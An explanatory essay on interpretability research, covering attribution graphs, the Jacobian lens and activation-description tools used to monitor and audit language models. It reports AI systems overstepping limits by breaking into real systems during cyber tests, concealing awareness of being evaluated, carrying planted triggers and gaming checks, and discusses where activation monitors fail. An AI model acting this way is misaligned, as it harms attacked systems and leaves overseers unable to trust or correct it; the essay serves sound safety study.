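contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

The researchers draw an arrow for each contribution, delete the weak ones, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the link between the two cities. The graph contained both routes. Suppose the features for saying "Austin" receive 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 0.5 from an error node. Most of the answer then comes from the two-step route, some from the shortcut, and about 8 per cent from something nobody can read. (These numbers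 are invented, but the routes are the ones in the graph.)

A graph of the replacement model doesn't prove how Claude itself works, so the researchers tested it by changing Claude's own activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had finalised their feature labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to argue that they fitted their interpretation to the results.

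The team also did not expect to find that Claude, which produces one word at a time, sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts the line. Asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, and changing them there altered the final word. The same change at other positions had no effect. The team found planned words in about half the poems it examined.

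Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is their own judgement of a tool they built. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms and simplified what they found before publishing it. Their discoveries about how a model can work are impressive, and they refute the idea that a language model only ever improvises its next word. But the prompts that matter most for safety are those on which a model behaves unexpectedly, and these could easily be among the other three quarters.

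### Why the team changed its priorities

Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the current needs of safety work. The first is for monitors that read activations, because newer models put less of their reasoning into words.

The second need is to investigate incidents. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. It matters a good deal whether a model thought its target was a practice exercise or knew that it was attacking someone. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. His team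 has put a lot of work into these investigations.

By contrast, neither the outside investigators' report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident nor OpenAI's own report mentions interpretability, as Henry notes. He thinks this was partly because the tools are young. Google DeepMind's team had written that most of these tools struggle with large models working as agents over long chains of thought, which fairly describes what the investigators faced.

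Lindsey's third reason concerns *generalisation*, or how training on some situations shapes a model's behaviour in others. Developers would like to know before they train a model whether the training will have unwanted effects in other situations. In related work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, to find the ones responsible for a behaviour that the training had added, such as a response to a hidden trigger. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons had already learned.

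The programme therefore still includes basic science, in the form of research on model cognition and generalisation. But the team now also describes models at levels other than their smallest parts and connections. Knowing which concepts are active in a model can be useful without a full map of those connections, much as a doctor can use a patient's temperature without tracing every reaction that produces it.

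### The Jacobian lens

The team's Jacobian lens (J-lens), published in July 2026, works at this higher level. It translates the activations in a model's middle layers into a short list of words that the model has not written. In the Dallas example, a good lens should list "Texas" at some point, even though Claude writes only "Austin".

The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry gives how much one number in the model's output would change if one activation changed slightly. The researchers compute this table at a large number of positions in ordinary text and take the average, J, for each layer. To read a new activation list, h, they calculate roughly

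word scores = W · J · h

where W is the model's output layer, which turns numbers into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Because J is an average over many texts, it reflects what activations like these generally incline the model to say, which may not be the word it is about to write.

A noisy calculation can also distort the average. Suppose raising an activation increases the score of "Texas" at a rate of 3 in two passages, but a noisy calculation gives −12 in a third. The average is −2, so the lens would treat a sign of "Texas" as evidence against it. The improved version Anthropic announced in October sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. Across the team's tests, the new lens recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning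 more reliably.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens finds to the thoughts people can put into words and reason with, as opposed to automatic processing such as keeping their balance or recognizing letters. One experiment shows why this distinction matters for monitoring. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a model seems to use one route to process Spanish text automatically and another to report that the text is in Spanish and reason with that fact. When the researchers disrupted what the lens had found, only the reporting and reasoning got worse.

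A monitor based on the lens could therefore detect that a model was considering whether it was being tested, even if the model's written reasoning never mentioned it. But the monitor could miss a bad habit that operated through the automatic route. Elaborate scheming probably requires the kind of flexible reasoning that the lens can read, but a tendency to cut corners might not.

Anthropic has already used a related tool to audit a model, Claude Opus 4.6, before releasing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in prose and another to rebuild the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Both copies received more reward when the rebuilt activations were closer to the originals. During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed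 it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers then used other methods to confirm these findings.

The descriptions needed a separate check because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does nothing directly to make them true or even readable. Work on sparse autoencoders had already shown that a method can reconstruct well and still find the wrong features. The stronger evidence comes from a test in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had misaligned the model.

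### What a clean reading is worth

Interpretability may still miss real deception, even though researchers have used it to find planted problems. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

A calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and a tool catches 30 per cent of such models and never raises a false alarm. An alarm settles the matter. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to

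(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15 per cent

With a tool that catches 90 per cent, it would fall to about 2 per cent. Nobody knows the true catch rate for deception that arises by itself, because researchers have mostly tested their tools on deception they planted. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks the benefits for the systems that come before it would justify the investment.

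Others may think the money would be better spent on behavioural tests, which need only prompts and can run on models whose weights are secret. Events since Amodei's 2025 essay give this view some support. He expected interpretability to be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, but the most alarming evidence has come from what agents did to real systems. In OpenAI's case, investigators pieced it together from transcripts.

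But behavioural tests fail predictably when a model can recognise them, as the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. They can also miss knowledge that a model has but doesn't show. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. An organisation that relied on the scores would have thought the models safer than they were. It is probably sensible to use behavioural tests widely, since they take little effort, and to examine a model's internals when a wrong answer would have serious consequences or the model has reason to behave differently when tested.

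The objection about reassurance is harder to answer. Anthropic trains Claude, examines it, decides what to publish, and sells it partly on a reputation for safety. Lindsey says his team helps to communicate the causes of misalignment clearly to the public, so the people who explain Claude's misbehaviour work for the company that is accountable for it. Readers who see a striking diagram of Claude planning a rhyme may also assume that Anthropic understands much more of Claude than it does.

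In his essay, Amodei proposes using interpretability as a hidden test of a model's alignment. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train production models on the results, and should not consult them too often during a training run, because the model may learn to pass the test without being aligned. Commercial pressure encourages such training, as when Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested, used signals from inside a model to train it to hallucinate less.

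Anthropic has also let outsiders check some of the work. It published commentaries on the J-lens paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including one in which Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open model, and it has released code for several of its tools. This is good evidence that the methods work in general, but it doesn't let outsiders confirm what Anthropic reports about Claude, whose weights are private. Under the disclosure rules Amodei proposed, the public would learn which tests a company ran, but an independent party would have to rerun them to establish that the results were right.

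### Is the 2027 target on course?

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not define "reliably" or "most". Even if he meant the end of 2027, about thirteen months remain. The team expects its present research to help in 6 to 18 months, a period that extends past that date.

A fair test would have investigators use interpretability tools to search for problems that developers had confirmed in other ways, and would count both hits and false alarms. The audit of deliberately misaligned models comes closest, but real problems may be subtler than planted ones. The other evidence is mixed. Attribution graphs worked on about a quarter of prompts in a small model from 2024. Readable neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours, but they usually detect harmful text less well than ordinary trained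 classifiers. Lindsey still writes of the need to improve and evaluate methods for monitoring activations, which suggests that the tools do not yet catch most problems.

On this evidence, Anthropic will probably miss the target as Amodei worded it but have tools that find some important problems other methods overlook. This forecast is uncertain mainly because AI now does some of the research. Shone and Dunlap, for instance, had a Claude agent choose neurons for them, and work that once took a person weeks of reading may soon take an afternoon. But such agents also help developers build stronger models, so interpretability may not catch up even if research speeds up.
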